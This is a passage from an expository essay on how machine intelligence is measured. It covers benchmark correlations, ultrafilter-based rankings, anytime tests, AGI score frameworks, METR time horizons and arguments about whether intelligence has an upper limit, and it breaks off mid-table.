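Shared training data could produce the correlation in a contingent world, but sharing alone isn't enough, because identical models would have identical scores, with no variation to correlate. Some models must also get more resources for every skill. Suppose one company collects 100 examples for each of ten skills and another collects 300. If more examples always help, the second company's model will be better at all ten, even if practising one skill never improves another. A bigger computing budget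 would have the same effect. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor that reflected how much the models' developers spent.

Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the range of models compared. Among 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But it cautions that models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on nearly all of them. Benchmarks could disagree more if only recent models were compared.

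Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't practised, and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models have practised. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training a model on one skill and measuring the others before and after.

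In either case, the index can be useful for choosing among current models, but it could mislead when applied to a system built differently from them. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field.

### Kelly's many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects a single scale of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium in 2017, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If it had only one, he says, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and we have no scientific evidence for any such order. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways.

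Kelly adds that no mind can be best at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. He compares thinking with physical strength and speed. Machines as a class outperform people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person can do.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than the writer because they are better at every one of those skills. In the same way, one mind can exceed another on every dimension of intelligence.

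I think the reply is right. Kelly's trade-offs limit minds with the same resources, but a mind with more resources can still be better at everything. A mind with 12 points to divide between two abilities might choose (9, 3), (3, 9) or (6, 6), and none of these beats another on both. A mind with 24 points can choose (12, 12), which beats all three on both abilities. The no-free-lunch theorems don't support Kelly's argument either, since they apply when all problems count equally.

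A commenter on the reply raises a better objection: we know which skills make a good centre fielder, but we know much less about what makes up intelligence. Someone has to decide which dimensions matter, and a longer list makes it more likely that the human will keep a lead somewhere. Even if the human does, the choice of weights may not change the ranking. Suppose a machine scores 9 on three abilities and 2 on a fourth, while a human scores 3 on all four. The machine has the higher weighted average unless the fourth ability gets at least 6/7 of the total weight.

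Kelly was less certain in August 2026, when he listed whether intelligence is "one dimension or many" among the things nobody knows.

### Environments as voters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proposes ranking agents by treating environments as voters rather than by adding up scores. Each environment counts as a vote that agent A is more intelligent than agent B if A earns more total reward there, and as a vote for a tie if they earn the same.

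Simply counting votes doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three agents finish in these orders in three environments.

| Environment | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so none of the three comes first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. He set two conditions for any rule that combines voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one ranking. First, if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the final ranking must place the first above the second. Second, the order of any two candidates in the final ranking must depend only on how voters rank those two. With a finite number of voters, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which a single voter's preferences always prevail.

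For intelligence, a dictatorship would mean judging agents by one environment. Alexander shows why this is a poor test when agents and environments involve no chance. A second agent can match any agent's total reward in that environment by repeating the same list of actions and ignoring everything it observes.

But there are infinitely many environments, and Arrow's theorem doesn't cover infinitely many voters. In 1972 Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that the rules that meet his two conditions then correspond to ultrafilters. An ultrafilter specifies which sets of voters are large enough to decide an election. These winning sets have to obey four rules:

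- The empty set does not win.
- A winning set still wins if more voters join it.
- For any set of voters, either that set wins or everyone outside it does.
- The voters that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.

*Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) explains that the last rule prevents circular rankings. If one winning set ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, the voters who belong to both rank A above C, so they must be enough to win. In the example, environments 1 and 3 rank A above B, and environments 1 and 2 rank B above C. If both pairs are winning sets, environment 1 must win alone, which makes it a dictator.

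With infinitely many environments, some ultrafilters, which mathematicians call free, have no dictator. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide which agent is more intelligent, so if A does better than B in all but a million environments, A is more intelligent.

The method ranks every pair of agents. For agents A and B, the environments divide into those where A is ahead, those where B is ahead, and those where they tie. Exactly one of these groups wins. If two of them won, their overlap would win too, but that overlap is empty and the empty set doesn't win. If the first two groups both lose, the set of environments outside each of them wins. The overlap of those two sets is the group of ties, so the ties win.

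However, nobody can calculate the ranking. Suppose we number the environments and A does better in the odd-numbered ones while B does better in the even-numbered ones. One of these sets has to decide the ranking, but the four rules don't determine which. Someone would have to choose, and then make infinitely many other choices consistent with that one. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can exhibit a specific one. Alexander concedes that even Legg and Hutter's measure, which no program can compute exactly, is easier to work with.

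The method also ignores the size of each win, so earning 10,000 more reward than a rival in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times as large, so the size of a reward means little by itself.

This method still requires a choice like the choice of weights, because different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander considers this an advantage, since different ultrafilters might represent different types of intelligence. For example, suppose one agent stops as soon as it has earned a total reward of 1, while another keeps playing and sometimes earns much more but sometimes is heavily punished. Which is more intelligent depends on how much we dislike risk, and in Alexander's approach the choice of ultrafilter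 settles that question along with many others.

One of Alexander's theorems shows how much of an agent's performance a ranking of this kind can leave out. Suppose agent A does very well in every environment and agent B does badly in every environment. A third agent acts like A if its first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. If the environments that begin with an even number form a winning set, the third agent ranks exactly equal to A, although it does badly in all the others. If they don't, it ranks exactly equal to B.

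## Measuring humans and machines on a common scale

Epoch AI's index compares language models with one another. To compare a model with a person, or either with an octopus, researchers need a test that all three can take and a scale that is fair to each. They can derive the tasks from a mathematical theory, without reference to any species, or they can start from abilities that psychologists have measured in people and check how many a machine has.

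Ordinary IQ tests don't work as a common scale for humans and machines, because programmers can write fairly simple, specialised programs that score well on them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, also reject chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as yardsticks, since each is complex but specific. They and their colleagues have proposed a new field, universal psychometrics, to measure the abilities of any system, including animals, machines and groups. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, complained that every test in use either lacked a mathematical foundation or suited only some kinds of system, and that most had both faults.

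### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a practical test for agents of any intelligence and any speed. They called it an anytime test because the examiner had to be able to stop it at any moment and have an estimate, which would improve the longer the test ran.

In Legg and Hutter's measure, rewards are never negative, so even an agent acting at random builds up a score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's first change was to let rewards range from −1 to 1 and admit only balanced environments, in which a random agent averages zero. In one of their examples, a robot faces three cells, each with a button. Every round, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of the cells, in one of four equally likely arrangements. The button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the black ball's earns −1, and the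 empty cell's button earns nothing. The first cell holds the white ball in two of the arrangements and never holds the black one, so always pressing the first button earns 0.5 on average. Each of the other buttons averages −0.25, and random pressing averages zero. A robot that looked for the white ball each round and pressed its button would average 1.

The environments must also be reward-sensitive, which means that an agent's choices can always affect its later rewards. This rules out the permanent heavens and hells that Leike and Hutter used to make AIXI behave badly.

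The test then adapts to whoever is taking it. It starts with an environment of the lowest complexity, which lasts a microsecond. Each new environment lasts 50% longer than the last, and the complexity changes by half the average reward, so an average reward of 0.5 raises it by 25% and −0.5 lowers it by 25%. No environment appears twice. The final score is the average of the rewards from all the environments.

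Tying complexity to reward discourages one form of cheating. An agent might do well in easy environments, deliberately lose by a tiny margin to be sent back to more easy ones, and repeat this indefinitely. Under the formula, a tiny loss lowers the complexity only slightly, so the agent must give up a lot of reward to get back to the easy environments.

Speed heavily affects scores on the test. Because each environment lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, the first 35 each last less than a second and together take about three seconds. A person would score roughly zero on them. A 20-minute test has time for 49 environments, so a person who earned the maximum in the other 14 would average only about 0.29, while a fast enough program could get close to 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that speed matters less in a longer test, but the effect shrinks slowly. Even in a test lasting a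 full day, the highest average a person could earn would be only about 0.42. They also offer a version that counts actions instead of seconds, which removes the penalty for slowness.

In principle, this test can measure almost any mind. Its environments have no maximum complexity, so an agent far more capable than people would keep getting harder ones, although the agent's score could never exceed 1. Researchers could also test an octopus if they found suitable rewards and a way to present the choices.

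### Twenty people and a simple learner

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people (PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department) and to Q-learning, a standard program that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. This version did not take speed into account or adapt to the test-taker.

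Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine cells connected by various moves. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved among the cells in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The test-taker could see every cell but had to work out which character was which. An environment with n cells lasted 10 × (n − 1) moves, so the whole test took 350 moves, or about 20 minutes for a person. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given them a hint that the program didn't get.

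Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and the people earned 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or for any size of environment. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, as measured by how far a standard program could compress them. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for the people. This theoretical measure of difficulty therefore partly predicted the performance of two very different kinds of agent.

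Insa-Cabrera and colleagues nevertheless saw the result as evidence against the test. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought a test that gave it the same score as a group of academics was missing something. They concluded that a test might be valid for humans and for machines separately but fail to measure both on one scale. They suspected that the problem came from the universal distribution, which makes simple patterns likely and leaves little room for rich interaction. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) also gives this distribution as one reason why people did not do especially well.

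The experiment was small, and its results are compatible with people being ahead by about 0.05 or behind by about 0.09. It also favoured the program in some ways. For example, the experimenters had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on environments of the same type and kept the best. But even a lead of 0.05 would poorly reflect the difference between a person and a table of expected rewards.

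A defender of the theory could still accept the scores, since Legg and Hutter themselves had suspected that some learning algorithms might beat people in very simple environments. The experimenters rejected the scores because they already believed that people were more intelligent. That is a reasonable way to judge a definition that has to stay close to ordinary usage, but it makes humans the standard again.

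Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted future tests to include more environments that reward social ability and knowledge built up over time. Legg and Veness considered a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, or even one that resembled the real world, to give common challenges more weight. Either change would probably raise human scores, but the results would depend on somebody's view of which challenges are common.

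### A score for AGI

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of factor analysis. The list has ten broad areas, each worth 10% of the total score.

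| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

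The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can therefore try the tasks on a model and judge the results, but two people may arrive at different scores. One task for long-term memory storage is to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. Neither model earned any credit in that area.

Language models can partly make up for this with a large context window, which lets them use a great deal of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. They argue that relying on the window is expensive and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. This is a good practical objection, but requiring a machine to have the same separate abilities as a person could also penalise one that reached the same results by a different route.

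The total depends on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to reward breadth, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, and doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) focuses on the simple average. Multiplying the ten area scores, or taking the lowest, would give GPT-5 a score of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

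The score cannot show that a mind is far above the human range, because credit in each area is capped at 10%. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, and a model that proved important new theorems would get the same. The scale therefore does not extend to superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define separately as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It is also poorly suited to minds whose abilities are very different from ours. The researchers deliberately leave out touch and movement, and their example questions are in English, so most of what an octopus does well would earn no credit.

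### DeepMind's ten faculties

Shane Legg, who defined universal intelligence with Hutter, also co-authored Google DeepMind's human-based framework. The framework, presented in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

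Burnell and colleagues assess what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so a machine with an unfamiliar kind of memory could still get full credit. This makes it harder to decide what a test measures. For example, if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches. They would generally test a system together with its built-in tools, and give the same tools to the people it is compared with.

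Their protocol has three stages:

1. The system takes a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should check the results.
2. A large sample of people takes the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. The researchers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and present the ten results as a profile.

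A system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues present this as a starting point and give profiles only for hypothetical systems. They say there are large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

The percentage of people a system outperforms is a useful measure within the human range, but it cannot exceed 100. If the best person in the sample answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, a system that answers 81 and one that answers all 100 both outperform everyone. Reporting raw scores as well would distinguish them, but this would help only until systems began answering every question correctly. Burnell and colleagues also warn that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of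 human ability, so even outperforming everyone in the sample would need further scrutiny.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses, or generating images directly. They expect more such abilities to emerge and say that later versions of their list will have to incorporate them. The list already includes one, the ability to take in text without seeing or hearing it, but they require only that a machine understand the text as well as a person reading it would. A low score can therefore show that a system lacks the generality of human intelligence, but the scores may not reflect a system's unusual strengths.

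### Rating what each task demands

A benchmark score depends as much on the questions as on whoever answered them. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) therefore begin by rating the demands of each question. They wrote 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds. Five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

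In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look for the marble, one has to realise she doesn't know Anne moved it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus that five people reached after discussion. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions whose other demands are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would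 lower that percentage to below 40 without changing the ability score.

Unlike a general factor, this ability doesn't depend on which other models took the test. It can also be compared directly with the demands of a new question. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

To make more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model, using the questions' ratings and the model's results. On familiar kinds of question, these programs distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best rival methods. Their probabilities were considerably better calibrated, so a model succeeded on close to 70% of the questions to which its program gave a 70% chance. On tasks and benchmarks the programs had not seen, their predictions were substantially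 better than those of the best rival. This is stronger support than the anytime test has, because predictions about new tasks can be wrong. So far, the evidence comes only from language models answering questions in text.

The scales have no fixed top, and Zhou and colleagues say that adding questions at level 7 or 8 would hardly change the measured abilities of older models. But somebody would have to write those questions, know the answers and rate the demands correctly, which could be the main obstacle to measuring a mind much more capable than any person or existing model. A mind with very different kinds of abilities would need new scales. Failed predictions could reveal that need, since a machine's successes would be hard to predict if it relied on an ability that none of the scales covered, but they would not identify the missing ability.

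### Hours of human work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a single scale, the time skilled people take to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. A one-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for an hour or can reliably do an hour's work. METR tests each model on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

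| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the value for Opus 4.6. METR added Mythos Preview in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore the latest value in the table within the reliable range.

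A made-up example shows why the estimates become unreliable. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take people 16 hours, and a model completes eight of them, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. If the odds halve whenever the task length doubles, they become even at 64 hours, which is the model's time horizon. With one success fewer, the estimate would be about 37 hours, and with one more it would be 144. If doubling the length instead cuts the odds to a quarter, eight successes imply a horizon of only 32 hours. Longer tasks would be needed to tell which estimate is right.

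METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to find out how long skilled people take to complete them. Anthropic estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 128 hours within a year, and a person would need more than three working weeks for each attempt at a task of that length.

Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues count the amount of work separately from the abilities it requires, because ten simple additions take longer than one but don't require better arithmetic. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Its time horizon would be ten times as long, although no single step was harder. The added reliability is valuable in long projects, but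 it is different from being able to solve a problem that was previously too hard.

Even with unlimited money for testing, the scale would end at tasks that no person can complete, because there would be no human time to record. It also works poorly for a mind whose strengths are very different from ours. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand requires a million single-digit multiplications, which would take about 278 hours at one per second. A short program can do it almost instantly, but it fails at nearly everything a person can do in a minute. The program's success is so weakly related to how long tasks take people that no single time horizon could describe it.

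## Whether there is a highest level of intelligence

Several tests that compare people with machines stop working at or slightly above the human level, so they cannot establish whether intelligence has a limit.

Whether intelligence has a highest level depends on how we measure it. On Legg and Hutter's measure, one ideal agent reaches the highest possible score. But if we judge programs by which sequences they can learn to predict, no program is best. Other researchers have built scales with no highest level.

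### A ceiling that no program reaches

Universal intelligence cannot exceed 1, because no environment gives a total reward above 1 and the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest score any agent can get, so the scale has a maximum as well as an upper bound. Leike and Hutter point out that this maximum must be below 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. Other environments always give the full reward, so every agent scores above 0. The lowest score belongs to an agent that avoids reward as skilfully as AIXI obtains it. Getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest, since reversing the rewards would turn one agent into the other.

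No program behaves exactly like AIXI, but if the measure discounts future rewards, a program can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Suppose each round's reward counts for 95% as much as the one before. Rewards after round 135 then make up less than 0.1% of the total. A look-up table that lists AIXI's actions for the first 135 rounds would therefore score within 0.001 of AIXI, whatever it did afterwards. With two possible responses per round, the table would need about 4 × 10⁴⁰ entries.

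For any given accuracy, the table is finite, so some program prints it. But no program can take the desired accuracy as its input and print a suitable table every time. If one could, an agent could use it to consult a more accurate table in each round. Some computable environment would then give no reward as long as an agent followed those tables, and full reward forever after its first departure from them. AIXI gives this environment some weight, which never falls below its starting value because the environment's predictions keep coming true. After enough rounds without reward, departing from the tables would clearly be the better choice. An agent that follows the tables never does this, so they can't all have the required accuracy.

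Bennett proposes a different ceiling, on how efficiently an agent can learn. An agent with a given vocabulary for describing the world learns most efficiently by always adopting the weakest rule that fits its examples, and the best vocabulary can express every distinction there is. Bennett concedes that such a vocabulary is unattainable in practice, because people can build only systems with finite vocabularies. He infers that artificial general intelligence will be safer, but more limited, than theorists have supposed. The ceiling alone does not show this, because a machine could fall far short of it and still far surpass humans.

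### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the open world

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether machines that design better machines could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. An upper limit on intelligence would seem to rule this out. Hutter uses games to show what such a limit would mean.

In a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe, where the goal is to win or at least not to lose, intelligence has a highest level. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and a program can work out the best move in every one. Programs also learn perfect play easily by playing against themselves. A faster computer would only make a perfect player quicker.

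Chess has a perfect strategy too. To find it, one would list every way the game could continue, mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, and work backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. But if each side took 40 turns and had 30 legal moves at each, there would be about 10¹¹⁸ continuations, too many to list. Players can therefore get closer to perfect chess but, in practice, never reach it.

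Chess ratings give an idea of how much room there is above human ability. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, higher than any human player before him, while by 2025 the best engines were above 3,600 on engine rating lists. Under the standard formula, a player rated D points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of the available points. With a gap of 720, the lower-rated player should score about 1.6 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. The comparison is rough because engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines.

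The ratings don't show how far the best engine is from perfect play. If a perfect player would take 75% of the points against it, that player's rating would be about 190 points higher. If the perfect player would take only 51%, the difference would be about 7 points.

The real world is far richer than chess, and Hutter thinks intelligence in it may have no upper bound. On his and Legg's measure, however, intelligence cannot exceed 1, because the weights of all environments add up to at most 1, however many harder ones there are. This limit comes at least partly from the way the formula adds up rewards, so it is weak evidence about whether there are always harder problems in the world.

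### Infinite intelligence by rescaling

Simple arithmetic can convert a score with an upper limit into one with no upper limit. Hutter gives the example of replacing a score I, which runs from 0 to 1, with 1/(1 − I).

| Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

Suppose perfect chess has a score of 1, and the best program's score rises steadily from 0 towards 1 over a year. On a scale that puts perfect play at infinity, the programs' intelligence shoots up towards infinity as the year ends, although they play exactly the same moves.

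Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. A program that scores 0.001 more than another seems only a tiny bit more intelligent, and a perfect program doesn't seem infinitely more intelligent than one that scores 0.001. But both scales rank the programs in the same order, so we cannot tell from the ranking which scale is right.

The rescaled number is sometimes more useful. If I is the chance of getting each step of a task right, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps up to and including the first mistake. Hutter also allows that among agents close to AIXI, a minute advantage might decide which survives, much as split seconds decide a race. Even on the rescaled measure, "infinite intelligence" would mean only a perfect score. Anyone who predicts infinite intelligence has to say which scale they are using and why its intervals are meaningful.

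### No program is the best predictor

Some limits apply to every program, however much time and memory it has. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies programs that are given the beginning of a sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

A program could predict the next bit of a sequence by guessing whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. We can construct a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the program's guess.

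| Bits so far | Program's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1010…, and the program gets every bit wrong. A second program, which starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit, makes only one mistake on this sequence. But the second program gets every bit of 1111… wrong, while the first program makes only one mistake on that sequence.

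The construction that counted against Hassabis's claim about Turing machines also defeats any prediction program, p. A short piece of extra code can run p and print the opposite of each guess. Guessing at random some of the time doesn't help p much, because the extra code can estimate how likely p is to make each guess and print the less likely bit, so p does no better than tossing a coin.

For every predictor p, there is also a better one. The improved program starts by predicting the sequence that defeats p, and switches permanently to p at the first bit that doesn't match. It learns the defeating sequence, which p cannot learn. It also learns everything p learns, because any sequence p can learn must differ from the defeating one at some point. The same method can then improve the new program, and so on forever.

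Universal intelligence can have a ceiling even if there is an endless series of better programs. For example, if an agent names a number n and earns 1 − 1/n, a larger n always earns more, but the reward stays below 1.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

A general-purpose predictor might still be simple. Some simple programs can learn complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. One might hope for an equally simple program that learns every sequence up to some high level of complexity.

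Legg proved that there is no highest level of intelligence. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. Reversing each of p's guesses produces a sequence that p can't learn. If the code for reversing the guesses takes 50 bits, this sequence has a complexity of at most p's own plus 50. Since p can't learn the sequence, its complexity must be more than 1,000 bits, so p's must be more than 950. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of at least about n.

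The predictor needn't be much more complex than that. Legg describes one that runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the data. To determine how long to wait for the programs, it needs a built-in count of those that go on printing forever. That count takes about n bits to write down, and no general method can compute it.

The difficult sequences are all extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that a single short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. This covers any sequence that anyone is likely to generate, so his theorem is less of a practical obstacle than it first appears. But the short program is too slow to be practical. After seeing 50 bits, it may have to run about 2⁵¹ programs for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total.

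### What mathematicians can prove

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Legg found a similar limit for predictors. Given any such set of axioms, if a level of complexity is high enough, nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to that level, even though such programs exist.

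The proof uses a hypothetical program that searches through all possible proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to a million bits. If it finds one, it prints that predictor. Describing the axioms, the search and the number one million might take fewer than 1,000 bits, so if the search succeeded, the program would be a description of the predictor in fewer than 1,000 bits. But by the previous theorem, the predictor's complexity has to be around a million bits, so the search never succeeds.

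Legg estimates that this limit begins at a complexity of around 1,000 bits, about as much as a line or two of text. He extends both theorems to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring it. He concludes that work on very general prediction methods must at some point become mainly experimental.

That conclusion depends on how much we require a proof to show. Mathematicians can still prove that a method works on a narrower class of sequences, and engineers could build a powerful predictor without being able to prove that it is one.

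### Hibbard's levels

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Bill Hibbard designs a scale on which harder problems always count for more. He objects to universal intelligence because success in a few simple environments outweighs success in all the complex ones, and because the agent's score includes rewards from the first round, although we let people learn before we judge them.

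His test is a game between a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor passes against an evader if it wins every round from some round on.

In one version, both players are machines with a fixed number of internal states, and level m contains every evader with at most m states. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes against all the evaders. Level 1 has only four:

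- always play 0
- always play 1
- copy the predictor's last choice
- play the opposite of the predictor's last choice.

A predictor can pass level 1 by keeping a list of the four evaders, playing whatever the first one remaining would play, and crossing out any that turn out to be wrong. If we treat the choice before the first round as 0, this predictor loses to the fourth evader in rounds 1 and 3 and wins every round after that. At level 2 it faces an evader that alternates between 0 and 1, which isn't on the list, so the predictor's intelligence is 1. Hibbard also records how many rounds a predictor needs before it stops losing, here three, to rank predictors that learn faster above slower ones at the same level.

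A predictor with a long enough list can pass any given level, so there is no highest level. But no predictor passes every level, because for each predictor there is an evader that runs a copy of it and plays the opposite. Hibbard concludes that computing resources are an important component of intelligence. He also describes a second version for ordinary programs, in which the evader gets more computing time per move at higher levels.

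On this scale, a predictor that beat every evader except the one that always plays 1 would have an intelligence of zero.

### Growth rates instead of levels

In the version with computing time, a predictor's number depends on the list of time limits that Hibbard chose, and he could have chosen another. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) therefore separate the central idea from the numbering. They measure a predictor's intelligence by how fast its opponents' computing time can grow from round to round while the predictor still beats them. A computing time of n² in round n counts as faster growth than 1,000n, because n² is larger in every round after the thousandth.

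There are several ways to measure growth, and each gives a different scale. Programmers often use big-O notation, which ignores constant factors, so 5n² and 100n² belong to the same class. A function in this class also belongs to the larger class for n³. An agent on this scale would therefore belong to many nested classes and have no single score.

No general procedure can compute an agent's level on Hibbard's original scale, or even determine which of two predictors ranks higher. For example, a predictor could play 1 until a certain program finishes running and play well from then on. Its rank depends on whether that program ever finishes, and there is no general method for finding out.

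Alexander and Hibbard suggest measuring an AI system's intelligence by telling it to play the prediction game. They admit that a system could play poorly and be very intelligent in other ways, and that one could just as well measure its chess rating. They prefer the prediction game partly because ability at it has no upper bound. Their measure has no highest level because of the task they chose, just as universal intelligence has a ceiling because Legg and Hutter capped the rewards.

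### Levels beyond infinity

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

Programs can stand for ordinals. Each one stands for the smallest ordinal above those of the programs it prints.

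| What the program does | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| Stops without printing anything | 0 |
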